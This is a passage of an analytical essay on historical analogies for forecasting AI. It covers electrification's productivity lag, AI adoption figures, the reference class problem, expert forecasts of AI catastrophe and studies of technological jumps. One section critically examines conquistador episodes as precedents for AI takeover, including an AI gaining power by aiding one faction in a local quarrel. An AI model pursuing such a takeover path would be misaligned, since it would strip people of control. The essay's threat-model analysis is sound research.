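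To explain why the gains came late, David drew on research into how factories distributed power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the stages in detail. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The overhead shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a main shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped. A large plant could have thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of oil drips that workers had to fill and adjust.

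The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a big motor and kept the rest of the equipment. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This let the mill use cheap water power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Manufacturers then tried "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines.

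The last stage was "unit drive", with a separate motor on each machine. Once power came through a wire, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up under a shaft. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey, because they no longer had to hold up heavy shafting. One department could shut down for changes while the others kept running. These changes saved much more than lower fuel use did, since energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs.

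Productivity followed the same timetable. In the figures Devine uses, output per hour of work in manufacturing rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, then by 72 percent between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen for forty years, rose by about half in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect from a cause common to all of manufacturing.

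David argued that electric motors brought modest gains until firms rebuilt their factories around them, and that firms had little reason to rebuild while the old plant still worked. He meant this as a lesson about computers, but in *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier version of the argument, he conceded that the comparison has many limitations if taken literally.

### What caused the delay

The dates and adoption figures are secure, but the causal reading is less so, and David himself later complicated it. David and Wright describe the 1920s as the meeting of electrification with a largely separate development, the end of mass immigration from Europe, which war interrupted and Congress then cut off. Relative to other prices, industrial wages rose to between 50 and 70 percent above their level a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong new reason to save labour. David and Wright also note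 that electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914. Without cheap power and expensive labour, the productivity surge might have come later or been smaller. Using growth accounting, David and others estimate that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of manufacturing's productivity growth in the decade.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) raise a broader challenge in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* They measured electricity use per factory worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War, and looked for a lasting rise in productivity growth in each country. The United States had one. Electricity adoption followed a similar path in Britain, France and Germany, but productivity did not. French productivity growth was fast in the 1920s and stalled in the 1930s.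 German growth was 2.1 percent a year before the First World War and 2.8 percent in 1925–1938, a difference too small to distinguish from the period's ordinary fluctuations.

Britain poses a different problem for David's account. In the early 1920s its factories used about as much electricity per worker as American ones had around 1907, so by his reasoning the large gains should still have been years away. But British manufacturing productivity grew about twice as fast between the wars as it had before 1913.

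Ristuccia and Solomou also compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Industries where electricity use per worker grew most did not have much faster productivity growth. The correlation was 0.22, so differences in electrification accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in productivity growth.

This is good evidence against any general law that a technology of this kind produces a productivity surge after a predictable delay. It is weaker evidence against David's account of American factories. Inflation, depression and exchange-rate policy could easily have hidden a benefit from electrification in Germany or France, as Ristuccia and Solomou acknowledge. And if the gains arrive only after a firm redesigns its plant, we should not expect electricity use and productivity to match closely over five years.

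The challenge that matters most for AI concerns what caused the delay. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studies American industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Electricity was most useful to industries that needed a lot of power, and in the early years it was cheap mainly near hydroelectric plants, because sending it far was costly or impossible. The researchers therefore compared power-intensive industries with others in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, and did the same in counties farther away.

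Near hydropower plants, power-intensive industries were already pulling ahead in 1900. By 1920, proximity to hydropower had added about 10 percent to the productivity growth of a power-intensive industry relative to one that needed little power. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these industries were also using more capital and had a different mix of workers, so reorganisation did not take decades there. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries across the whole country without accounting for location, they found the same long lag that David had. They conclude that electricity raised productivity quickly wherever it was cheap, and that most places had to wait for cheap electricity.

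As they admit, some of that early gain may reflect the cheap energy rather than anything special about motors. Even so, the result seriously weakens the claim that the difficulty of redesigning factories explains the whole forty years.

Records of individual factories offer some support to both sides. Damron's *Gains from Factory Electrification* (2025) covers 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10 percent relative to mills that did not, and very little of this gain came from adding machines or power. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were considerably more productive than mills that combined it with steam or water. David would predict this, although better-run mills may also have been the ones that electrified fully.

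But Damron also found obstacles that had little to do with layout. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity. Corporations adopted it more often than partnerships or individual owners, apparently because they had more capital. Steam-powered mills switched more readily than water-powered ones, whose owners had already paid for dams and wheels and got their energy almost free.

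The delay therefore had several causes, including redesign, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much each contributed. Before 1914, access to cheap power was probably at least as important as redesign.

### The case for slow diffusion of AI

In "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor build on David's account. By "normal" they mean that people will remain in control of AI and that it will change society through the same slow process as earlier inventions. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve within months, but adoption depends on how fast organisations, laws and habits change, so they expect AI's large economic effects to take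 decades.

They use electrification to show why. Factory owners who only replaced an engine with a motor gained little. The large gains required new layouts, new ways of organising work and new hiring and training practices, which firms had to discover by trial and error in one industry after another. On this view, a company that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves every procedure unchanged is like a factory that only replaced its engine.

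They also warn against mistaking widespread use for heavy use. An August 2024 survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most of these users did so rarely, and the researchers estimated that it assisted with 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

This argument meets Bartha's first condition better than most analogies in the AI debate, because it names the cause that is supposed to carry over. It is a weaker guide to the length of the delay, because the forty years partly reflect how long steam engines and mill buildings last and how long utilities took to build power lines. Even if organisations must redesign their work to benefit from AI, we can't tell from electrification whether they will need five years or thirty.

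### Differences that could break the link

AI reaches its users over networks that already exist. A mill owner far from a power station could not buy electricity, while almost any firm with an internet connection can start using a leading model today, often for free. This removes the main obstacle to adoption if Fiszbein and colleagues are right about what held factories back, and a smaller one if David is right. Firms still have internal work to do, such as connecting a model to their records and deciding what it may see and change.

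AI can also do part of the work of its own adoption. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that installed them, but an AI agent can write the software that links two old systems, turn paper procedures into instructions and draft training material for staff. This is the most important difference, because it bears directly on the cause that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. But AI can do only some of the work of adoption. A hospital that wants AI to read scans must also settle who is liable for a missed tumour, satisfy a regulator and persuade its radiologists, and a better model alone does not achieve any of these.

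The effect of the speed of improvement is less clear. A model that handles whole tasks requires less reorganisation than one that handles fragments, so each advance could make adoption easier. But a manager who expects a much better model next year has a reason to put off an expensive reorganisation built around this year's, so fast progress could delay reorganisation even while it speeds up casual use.

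The causes of the original delay carry over to AI to very different degrees:

| Cause of delay in factories | Evidence for it | How far AI shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Layouts built around shafts and belts | Fully electric mills outperformed partly electric ones (Damron) | Largely, as procedures and job divisions built around people |
| Old plant still worth running | Firms added motors to existing equipment (David and Wright) | Partly; old software and habits remain, but few buildings need replacing |
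| No cheap power nearby | Gains came early near hydroelectric plants (Fiszbein and colleagues) | Hardly at all for most firms in rich countries |
| Shortage of capital | Corporations electrified more often (Damron) | Little for ordinary users, more for large custom projects |
| Cheap labour before 1914 | Productivity surged once wages had risen (David and Wright) | Varies by country and occupation |

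Overall, this suggests that AI will spread faster than electricity did, because important obstacles have mostly gone. But the obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise remains, so this is not evidence that AI will spread instantly.

### Capability and use in 2026

By late 2026 there was enough evidence to test parts of both positions, as long as measures of AI capability are kept separate from measures of AI use.

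AI capability has grown extremely fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", METR (November 2026) reported that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The tasks are largely software, and a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to catch its failures. Even so, the slow spread of electric motors is not a sound basis for arguing that AI itself is improving slowly.

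Use has grown much more slowly. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. Use at work is rising gradually. Gallup's "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) found that in the third quarter, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. The gap between trying AI and relying on it, which Narayanan and Kapoor noticed in the 2024 figures, remains.

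The effect on profits is smaller again. In McKinsey's survey, "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. This is a weak measure because it depends on what managers believe and counts a tiny effect the same as a huge one, so a company's small gain could become much larger without changing the figure. Still, if AI were quickly removing the obstacles to its own adoption, one would expect more companies to be reporting an effect.

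Businesses have adopted AI quickly compared with electricity. The North Carolina mills are the nearest match to the Census figure, since both count any use at all. Only one mill in twenty used electricity in 1905, more than twenty years after Edison began selling it. A quarter of American businesses were using AI four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even this comparison somewhat overstates how much faster AI has spread, because connecting a mill to electric power was a major investment, while a firm can count as an AI user if its staff consult a chatbot.

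So the evidence on use fits Narayanan and Kapoor's general claim that adoption lags well behind capability, but it is little help in judging their timetable. Four years of modest effects on profit would be likely early in either a ten-year or a thirty-year process.

Another explanation for the lag is that the models are not yet good enough for much ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and described the results in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch is only one employer, and an unusual one, but if its experience is common, many firms are sensibly waiting rather than failing to reorganise.

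This resembles the disagreement between David and Fiszbein's group. If the main obstacle is reorganisation, better models will do little for profits until firms change how they work. If the main obstacle is that models aren't useful enough, adoption could speed up sharply once they are reliable enough for a given job, much as industries near cheap hydropower gained almost at once. The high use of AI among computing firms, where models are strongest, is some evidence for the second explanation. It is far from decisive, because these firms also have staff who find new software easy to adopt.

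We can learn little from these figures about dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. A criminal needs only one capable model to attack a hospital's computers, and an AI company can use its newest system in its own research before releasing it to customers. Electrification is evidence about how long ordinary firms take to benefit from a new technology. People who cite it as a reason to worry less about AI in general are applying a conclusion about average productivity to events that a handful of users could cause.

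### Barnett's objection to analogies

Matthew Barnett doubts that analogies should have much weight in this debate. In *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024), he accepts that they can help explain an idea, but he objects that people offer them as arguments and that they give the impression of a specific and credible model of AI where none exists. One of his examples is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of building advanced AI to inviting a superior alien species to Earth.

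Barnett's sharpest point is that people who worry about AI apply a double standard to analogies. They are quick to find the flaw when someone says that AI is just a tool like Google Maps. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, replies that engineers designed Google Maps and wrote the code that determines what it does, whereas nobody designs an AI system's behaviour in that way. Barnett agrees that the comparison is bad, but asks whether it is much worse than the popular claim that AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees.

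Bartha's conditions help to answer him. The Google Maps comparison fails because the program's predictability comes from the way people wrote it, and AI lacks that source of predictability. The chimpanzee comparison names a plausible cause, since human intelligence is a large part of why humans control the fate of chimpanzees. But chimpanzees did not build humans, train them, or choose which ones to keep. Whether that breaks the link between intelligence and control depends on how well people can shape and check AI systems, which cannot be learned from chimpanzees. The alien comparison is weaker because nobody has observed a visit from aliens, so there is no source case from which to learn a cause.

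Barnett's objection has less force against electrification, where researchers can examine hundreds of mills and argue about why some gained more than others. It still applies to the usual argument, which goes straight from "electricity took forty years" to "AI will take decades". The objection applies equally to reassuring and frightening analogies, though most of Barnett's own examples are frightening.

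Barnett prefers detailed arguments about AI systems themselves. That is reasonable where such arguments exist, but nobody has a tested model of how a whole economy absorbs a technology like AI, and anyone who ignores earlier cases will probably rely on intuition. Electrification at least gives researchers an idea of what to measure. They could compare firms that have rebuilt their work around AI with firms that have only added it to existing routines, as Damron did with fully and partly electric mills. A large gap between the two would support Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation with evidence about AI, so the argument would no longer depend much on what happened in the 1920s.

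## How cases are chosen and reference classes drawn

Anyone who uses electrification as a guide to AI has already grouped AI with technologies that firms adopt for profit. Using nuclear weapons as the guide instead puts AI in a different group, with a different record. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem. They debated it long before people worried about AI and have no agreed solution.

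### From Reichenbach to Hájek

Suppose an insurer wants to know the probability that a fifty-year-old man will live to sixty. One possible answer is the share of all fifty-year-old men who do. But this man smokes, which lowers his chances, and runs marathons, which raises them. He also belongs to many other classes, each with its own survival rate.

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, gave the standard advice in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. An insurer estimating whether a fifty-year-old male smoker will live to sixty should use the death rate for fifty-year-old male smokers rather than for all men, but should stop narrowing the class before it has too few people to give a reliable rate. A class containing only the applicant has no statistics until his outcome is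 known.

Reichenbach saw that his rule doesn't always settle which class to use. The insurer may have good figures for smokers and for marathon runners, but hardly any for people who are both. Neither class is narrower than the other, and no formula combines their two rates into the one the insurer needs. Reichenbach could only suggest collecting more data on marathon runners who smoke.

Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem also affects the rivals of the frequency theory, though many philosophers took it to be a defect of that theory alone. One rival counts equally possible outcomes, but the count depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Another treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, and the tendency depends on which features of the set-up the description includes.

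A third theory treats probability as a person's degree of belief. Its most permissive form avoids the reference class problem because it allows any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory theories" because they don't explain why anyone should be guided by the probabilities. Adding a rule that beliefs should match known frequencies brings the problem back, because the rule must specify which frequencies to use.

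Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. On this view, a man who smokes and runs has one probability of reaching sixty given that he smokes and another given that he runs, but no "real" probability apart from such conditional ones. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical question open, because an insurer still has to decide which figure to use. Similarly, people who estimate AI risk by judgement and say they don't need reference classes still have to decide which facts about AI to base that judgement on.

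### Four classes for AI

The record of all new technologies is poor evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, defined here as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. None of the many thousands of past inventions has caused one, so the base rate is practically zero and rests on a large sample. But nearly all of those inventions are things like zips and dishwashers, which could not have killed a tenth of humanity under any circumstances, whereas AI might be able to.

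General-purpose technologies are a much smaller class. Suleyman counts 24, and none of them seems to have caused a catastrophe either, but 24 cases is not many. If one such technology in ten caused a catastrophe, there would still be about an 8 percent chance of seeing none in 24.

The rate of zero also depends on the definition. A well-known list of 24 general-purpose technologies by the economist Richard Lipsey and his colleagues includes the three-masted sailing ship. Such ships carried Europeans and their diseases to the Americas, where by one estimate about 55 million people, roughly a tenth of humanity, had died by 1600. Those deaths took a century rather than five years, but counting them and attributing them to the ships raises the rate to one in 24.

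Weapons kill people by design, so putting AI in that class implies that some deaths are nearly certain. No weapon has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale. Nuclear weapons have come closest, and an estimate based on them depends mostly on how seriously one takes the close calls.

The frightening base rates come from classing AI as a more capable rival to humans, because in that class the weaker party nearly always loses everything. At least four other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, were alive 100,000 years ago, and all disappeared as *Homo sapiens* spread, though scientists still disagree about how much our species caused this. If the class includes every animal that humans have met, the rate falls, because rats and crows have benefited from us.

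Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't help much here. The narrowest description of AI, a machine that can do most of what people can do, covers no past case. Widening the class until the statistics become reliable leads back to new technologies in general, where the statistics are reliable mainly because the class includes so many irrelevant cases.

People also tend to assume their conclusion when they choose a reference class. They disagree mostly about whether AI will act as a rival with aims of its own. Someone who starts from the Neanderthals has already assumed that it will, while starting from the history of inventions means assuming that AI will remain a tool.

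### How forecasters split

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions, to estimate the likelihood of various threats to humanity and to try to persuade one another. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, as defined above, was 12 percent among AI specialists and about 2 percent among superforecasters. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and 0.4 percent.

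*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up study in April and May 2023, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and tried to find out why. The "concerned" group, all of them specialists, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The institute had picked people for their disagreement, so these figures show how far apart well-informed people can be, not what most specialists or most forecasters think.

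The participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would do most to change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by about one point. Neither group moved much toward the other during the study, and the institute found little sign that this was because people had misunderstood or ignored the arguments.

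A difference in general outlook seems to explain more. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with several theoretical steps, which the concerned group gave more weight. In effect, the sceptics treated AI as the latest in a long series of technologies that humanity has survived, while the concerned group thought that a machine as capable as people would not belong to that series.

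But the choice of class can't be the whole disagreement. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that much of the dispute is about when AI will become dangerous. Sceptics who accept a 30 percent risk over a millennium evidently don't class AI with dishwashers, and are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect its effects to be large but to take a long time.

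### Three conquests as precedents for AI takeover

A reference class can also mislead when researchers select on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they turned out a certain way. Someone who interviews only successful company founders will learn that they took big risks, but not that other founders took the same risks and went bankrupt.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo made an argument about AI that is open to this objection. He was answering people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it was stronger than everyone else combined. They reasoned that China is far more capable than any individual and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than China.

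He replied with three episodes from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who never had more than a few thousand men, took the ports of Hormuz, Goa and Malacca for Portugal and so gained control of much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

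Kokotajlo argued that these men had better technology and more cunning than their opponents, but not vastly better. They also knew little about the places they attacked, and they quarrelled among themselves. If a small force can occasionally take over a huge region with a modest advantage, an AI may not need godlike powers either. He acknowledged that he was not a historian and had relied on Wikipedia, and he wrote that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

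The most serious early objection was that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquests succeeded. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and two of his other sons then fought a civil war over the throne. In Mexico it struck Tenochtitlan in 1520, after the inhabitants had driven the Spaniards out and before Cortés came back to besiege the city. If this objection is right, the conquests are a warning about engineered pandemics more than about clever minorities.

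Kokotajlo answered that an empire of ten million people that lost 90 percent of them would still outnumber Pizarro's band by thousands to one, and that disease didn't help Afonso. His critics replied that such a state would keep less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command would collapse too. He then pointed out that the early epidemics probably killed closer to half the population, and that much of the later loss came in further waves. The Black Death did comparable damage in Europe, yet no small band of foreigners took over a kingdom there, which is some evidence that an epidemic isn't enough by itself. But Europe's neighbours were dying of the same plague, whereas many of the Spaniards in Mexico were already immune to smallpox.

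Unusually for this debate, he also wrote down what he expected to find and how confident he was before reading further, and he later scored the results in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He was 80 percent sure he would conclude that Cortés had more than a one-in-ten chance of winning without the epidemic, and he did conclude this, partly because Cortés had dominated the Aztec government for months before smallpox arrived. He was 60 percent sure he would find that disease helped the Spaniards keep control afterwards, but he found little evidence of it. He also ranked steel armour above horses at first, and afterwards reversed the order.

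The weakness of the exercise is that Kokotajlo scored himself against a single nineteenth-century history. Judging by its description, the book was William Prescott's account of the conquests, which specialists have spent decades trying to replace. One commenter pointed this out and recommended the historian Matthew Restall. Kokotajlo has since read several more books and stands by his argument.

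### Restall's revision

Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books on the Spanish conquest and considers it "misleading" to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires, since on the newer view they did not. Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that black and indigenous fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that local people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, joined Cortés because he was useful to them. Dyck notes that Restall has since criticised his own phrase "native allies", because local leaders often did the recruiting.

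The army that took Tenochtitlan had tens of thousands of indigenous warriors and only some hundreds of Spaniards, which undermines the numbers in Kokotajlo's argument. He would say the alliances are central to his case, because outsiders with little strength of their own found local factions willing to fight beside them and ended up ruling friends and enemies alike.

That is a good reply, but it changes the lesson of the conquest of Mexico from a small force beating a large one to an outsider gaining power by being useful to one side in a local quarrel. An AI that followed this path would depend on people who wanted its help against others, so anyone looking for signs of a takeover should watch the people seeking its help at least as closely as the AI's abilities.

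Restall also rejects the idea that the conquest was complete within a few decades. The Incas held out at Vilcabamba until 1572, and the Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala, who first sided with the Spaniards, rose against them twice. Kokotajlo thinks this matters little for AI. He argues that the key moment is when people can no longer throw the invader out, even if the worst effects take another century to arrive. That seems right, though such a moment is much harder to date than the fall of a city.

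Scholars also disagree about how modest the Spaniards' advantage was. Some military historians think indigenous American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia, and that horses, steel or disciplined formations might each have been enough to win. If they are right, the conquests show what an enormous advantage can achieve but are no evidence about a small one. Alan Covey, in one of the books Dyck reviews, plays down technology and gives examples of Incas capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. Kokotajlo's argument requires the gap to have been small, and it is more vulnerable on this point than on disease.

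### The expeditions that failed

Even if Kokotajlo is right about all three episodes, he chose them because the invaders won. He has said that they were so close together in time and place that luck or individual genius seemed unlikely to explain them, but the successes are what drew him to that time and place. The cases are also not independent, since Pizarro had interviewed Cortés and planned his campaign accordingly.

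Plenty of similar ventures went badly. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, four of whom reached Mexico alive. Pedro de Alvarado, who had served under Cortés, led an expedition from Guatemala in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of his people, most of them indigenous, died of cold crossing the Andes, and the rest arrived to find another Spaniard had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 and had lost it by 1556. Chinese ships drove off the Portuguese in 1521, and Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513.

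Not all of these failures count against Kokotajlo. Alvarado lost to the weather and to other Spaniards, not to the Incas, and the Welsers' colony passed to Spain rather than back to its inhabitants. But the failures matter a great deal for the base rate. Three successes are a 60 percent success rate if five comparable expeditions set out, and a 10 percent rate if thirty did. To find out which is closer, someone would have to list the comparable expeditions first and only then check which succeeded.

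Failed conquests may also reveal what made the successful ones possible. Hennessy, a historian of the Caribbean, observes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic and forest peoples stayed unconquered for centuries. Pizarro could give orders to the Inca empire through its captive emperor, a method that wouldn't work on people who had no emperor. If this carries over to AI, a society that runs everything through a few central systems would be easier to take over. Someone who studied only Cortés and Pizarro would probably miss this, because both attacked empires.

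None of this refutes the limited claim that such takeovers are occasionally possible. On both Prescott's account and Restall's, the Spaniards in Mexico never had more power than everyone else combined, and they still ended up in charge. So the three cases are enough to reject the rule Kokotajlo was arguing against, but they don't show that an AI takeover is likely.

### Attempts to collect cases systematically

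The research group that published Kokotajlo's post has also run a much more systematic project on a different question, how often technological progress jumps suddenly. The answer matters for AI because a jump in capability would leave little time to prepare.

Contributors to AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many from questions they had posted on Facebook and Quora, and investigated some as case studies (AI Impacts 2019). For each case, they chose measures of progress, such as the longest bridge span, and traced them over time. They measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). If the record span had been growing by a metre a year and a new bridge added 150 metres, the jump would be worth about 150 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least a century, and robust if it clearly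 broke with the earlier trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports on 21 case studies covering 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Sixty-three separate events produced 88 such jumps, 39 of them large. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. They include the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per unit of weight, and the George Washington Bridge in New York, which set a record for length but had no wider effect comparable to the bomb's.

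AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, or about 32 percent. It mostly investigated cases that looked likely to be discontinuous, so this figure doesn't estimate the chance that an arbitrary technology will have such a jump. This is again selection on the outcome, though milder than Kokotajlo's, and the group states it openly. The figure also counts jumps over each trend's whole history, so it isn't an annual rate. If the trends averaged 200 years each, a length assumed only for illustration, 12 in 38 would mean roughly one jump per trend every 600 years.

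Other problems are harder to correct. The contributors' methods varied over the years. There are many ways to measure a technology, and someone who tries enough of them will probably find a jump. Several jumps seem to have come from a sudden increase in spending rather than a new idea, so their relevance to AI depends on whether someone is likely to suddenly spend far more on it.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a list of 50 technologies that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind, and finds "big" ones in 12. If a third of those would pass the stricter test of being large and robust, the share is 4 in 50, or 8 percent, well below the other study's 32 percent. We would expect a difference in this direction if the choice of cases had inflated the higher figure. But the third is a guess, and one study counts technologies while the other counts trends.

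AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* bears on a different belief, that nobody ever turns down a valuable technology. It collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would not fall directly on them. Possible examples include the genetic engineering of humans and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The definition sensibly excludes restraint out of self-interest. A government that gives up a bomb programme because it feels safer without one gives little reason to think that an AI company would make a sacrifice for strangers.

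This AI Impacts project collects case studies and does not estimate how often restraint happens. Every successful case in it is one of restraint, which is enough to refute the belief that restraint never happens. But AI Impacts also wants to know under what circumstances ethical concerns can overcome large incentives, and for that it would need cases where people faced similar incentives and went ahead. It is also hard to know when a case is over. Governments have so far held back from cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, but one could start next year.

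### Reference class tennis and the "outside view"

Two people can argue indefinitely if each has found a reference class that suits them. One says that no new technology has ever ended civilisation. The other answers that more capable species tend to displace less capable ones. The first replies that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Forecasters call this "reference class tennis". Both people may be right about the records they cite, but they have no rule for deciding which class to use.

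The argument often depends on the "outside view", forecasting from the record of similar cases, as opposed to the "inside view", forecasting from a model of the case itself. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who did much to popularise the terms, once belonged to a team that expected to finish a school curriculum in about two years. A colleague then recalled that around 40 percent of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The outside view worked because it was obvious which cases were similar.

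In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the phrase. He had once recommended the outside view enthusiastically, but over two years he had heard people use the name for reference class forecasting in Kahneman's sense, extending a trend line, deferring to experts, correcting for their own biases, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. The research behind the outside view's reputation supports using real statistics on real classes, and he thought people were relying on that reputation to justify methods the research did not support. He still likes reference classes and analogies, but he advises people to say which method they are using.

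Some forecasters think he went too far. One argued that the looser habits can still be worth having, because most people would otherwise rely on something worse. Another objected to making the ban permanent, since people are supposed to avoid a word only for a while, to help them think about what they meant by it. Both points are reasonable, but neither is a reason to prefer the vague phrase when a precise one is available.

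A stronger reply about reference class tennis is that every question in a forecasting tournament also belongs to many classes, and good forecasters use them anyway. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) helps explain how. Someone who makes thousands of predictions about people can compare them with what happened in many overlapping groups, such as smokers and runners, and correct the predictions for any group where they were consistently too high or too low. This makes the whole set of predictions more accurate without settling the right probability for any single person. Whether advanced AI leads to catastrophe is a single case, so nobody can correct a forecast of it in this way.

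## How well analogies have predicted

Researchers have tested forecasting by analogy on strikes, takeovers, films and railways. Such cases are common and end within a few years, so success with them is only weak evidence that analogies work for AI. Failure would be more worrying, because a method that can't predict how a pay dispute will end is unlikely to do better with harder cases.

### Eight disguised conflicts

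In the most direct test, *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts would end. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile bid for a telephone company and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. The researchers disguised cases that experts might recognise, kept each description to two pages and offered three to six possible outcomes. Random guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time.

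Some experts picked an outcome unaided. Others listed similar cases they knew, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and noted which possible outcome its result most resembled. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome matched to the most similar case as the forecast, whatever the expert expected. The unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The structured method was right 46 percent of the time and did better in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, which unaided experts predicted well.

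A longer working version, Green and Armstrong (2004), breaks the results down by how many similar cases an expert could think of. Forecasts were 38 percent accurate when experts thought of only one case, compared with 34 percent when they tried the method and could think of none. With two or more cases, accuracy rose to 56 percent. It reached 60 percent when the expert also had direct experience of the closest case, though that figure rests on only 23 forecasts. People who argue about AI from a single historical episode are much like the experts with one case, who gained very little accuracy from it.

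Experts who could name several cases probably did better because they knew more about that kind of conflict, and so had a better chance of naming one that matched closely. Combining more cases doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of pooling all 210 analogies, accuracy fell to about 40 percent. Experts with five or more years of experience in conflict management also did slightly worse than those with fewer.

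The experts also made poor use of their own analogies. They made 22 predictions that their analogies did not support, and only 25 percent of those were right. Following the rule would have raised that to 45 percent. In a related study of unaided experts, the 68 high-confidence forecasts were less accurate (28 percent) than the 35 low-confidence ones (41 percent), according to a summary by the professional society INFORMS, *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

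Green and Armstrong used only eight conflicts and did not assign experts to the methods at random. The structured method took more work and drew fewer replies, so the people who completed it may have been more careful to begin with. Applying the findings to AI is a larger problem, because the best results came from people who had lived through several similar cases, and nobody has lived through a transition to advanced AI.

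### Resemblances that should not matter

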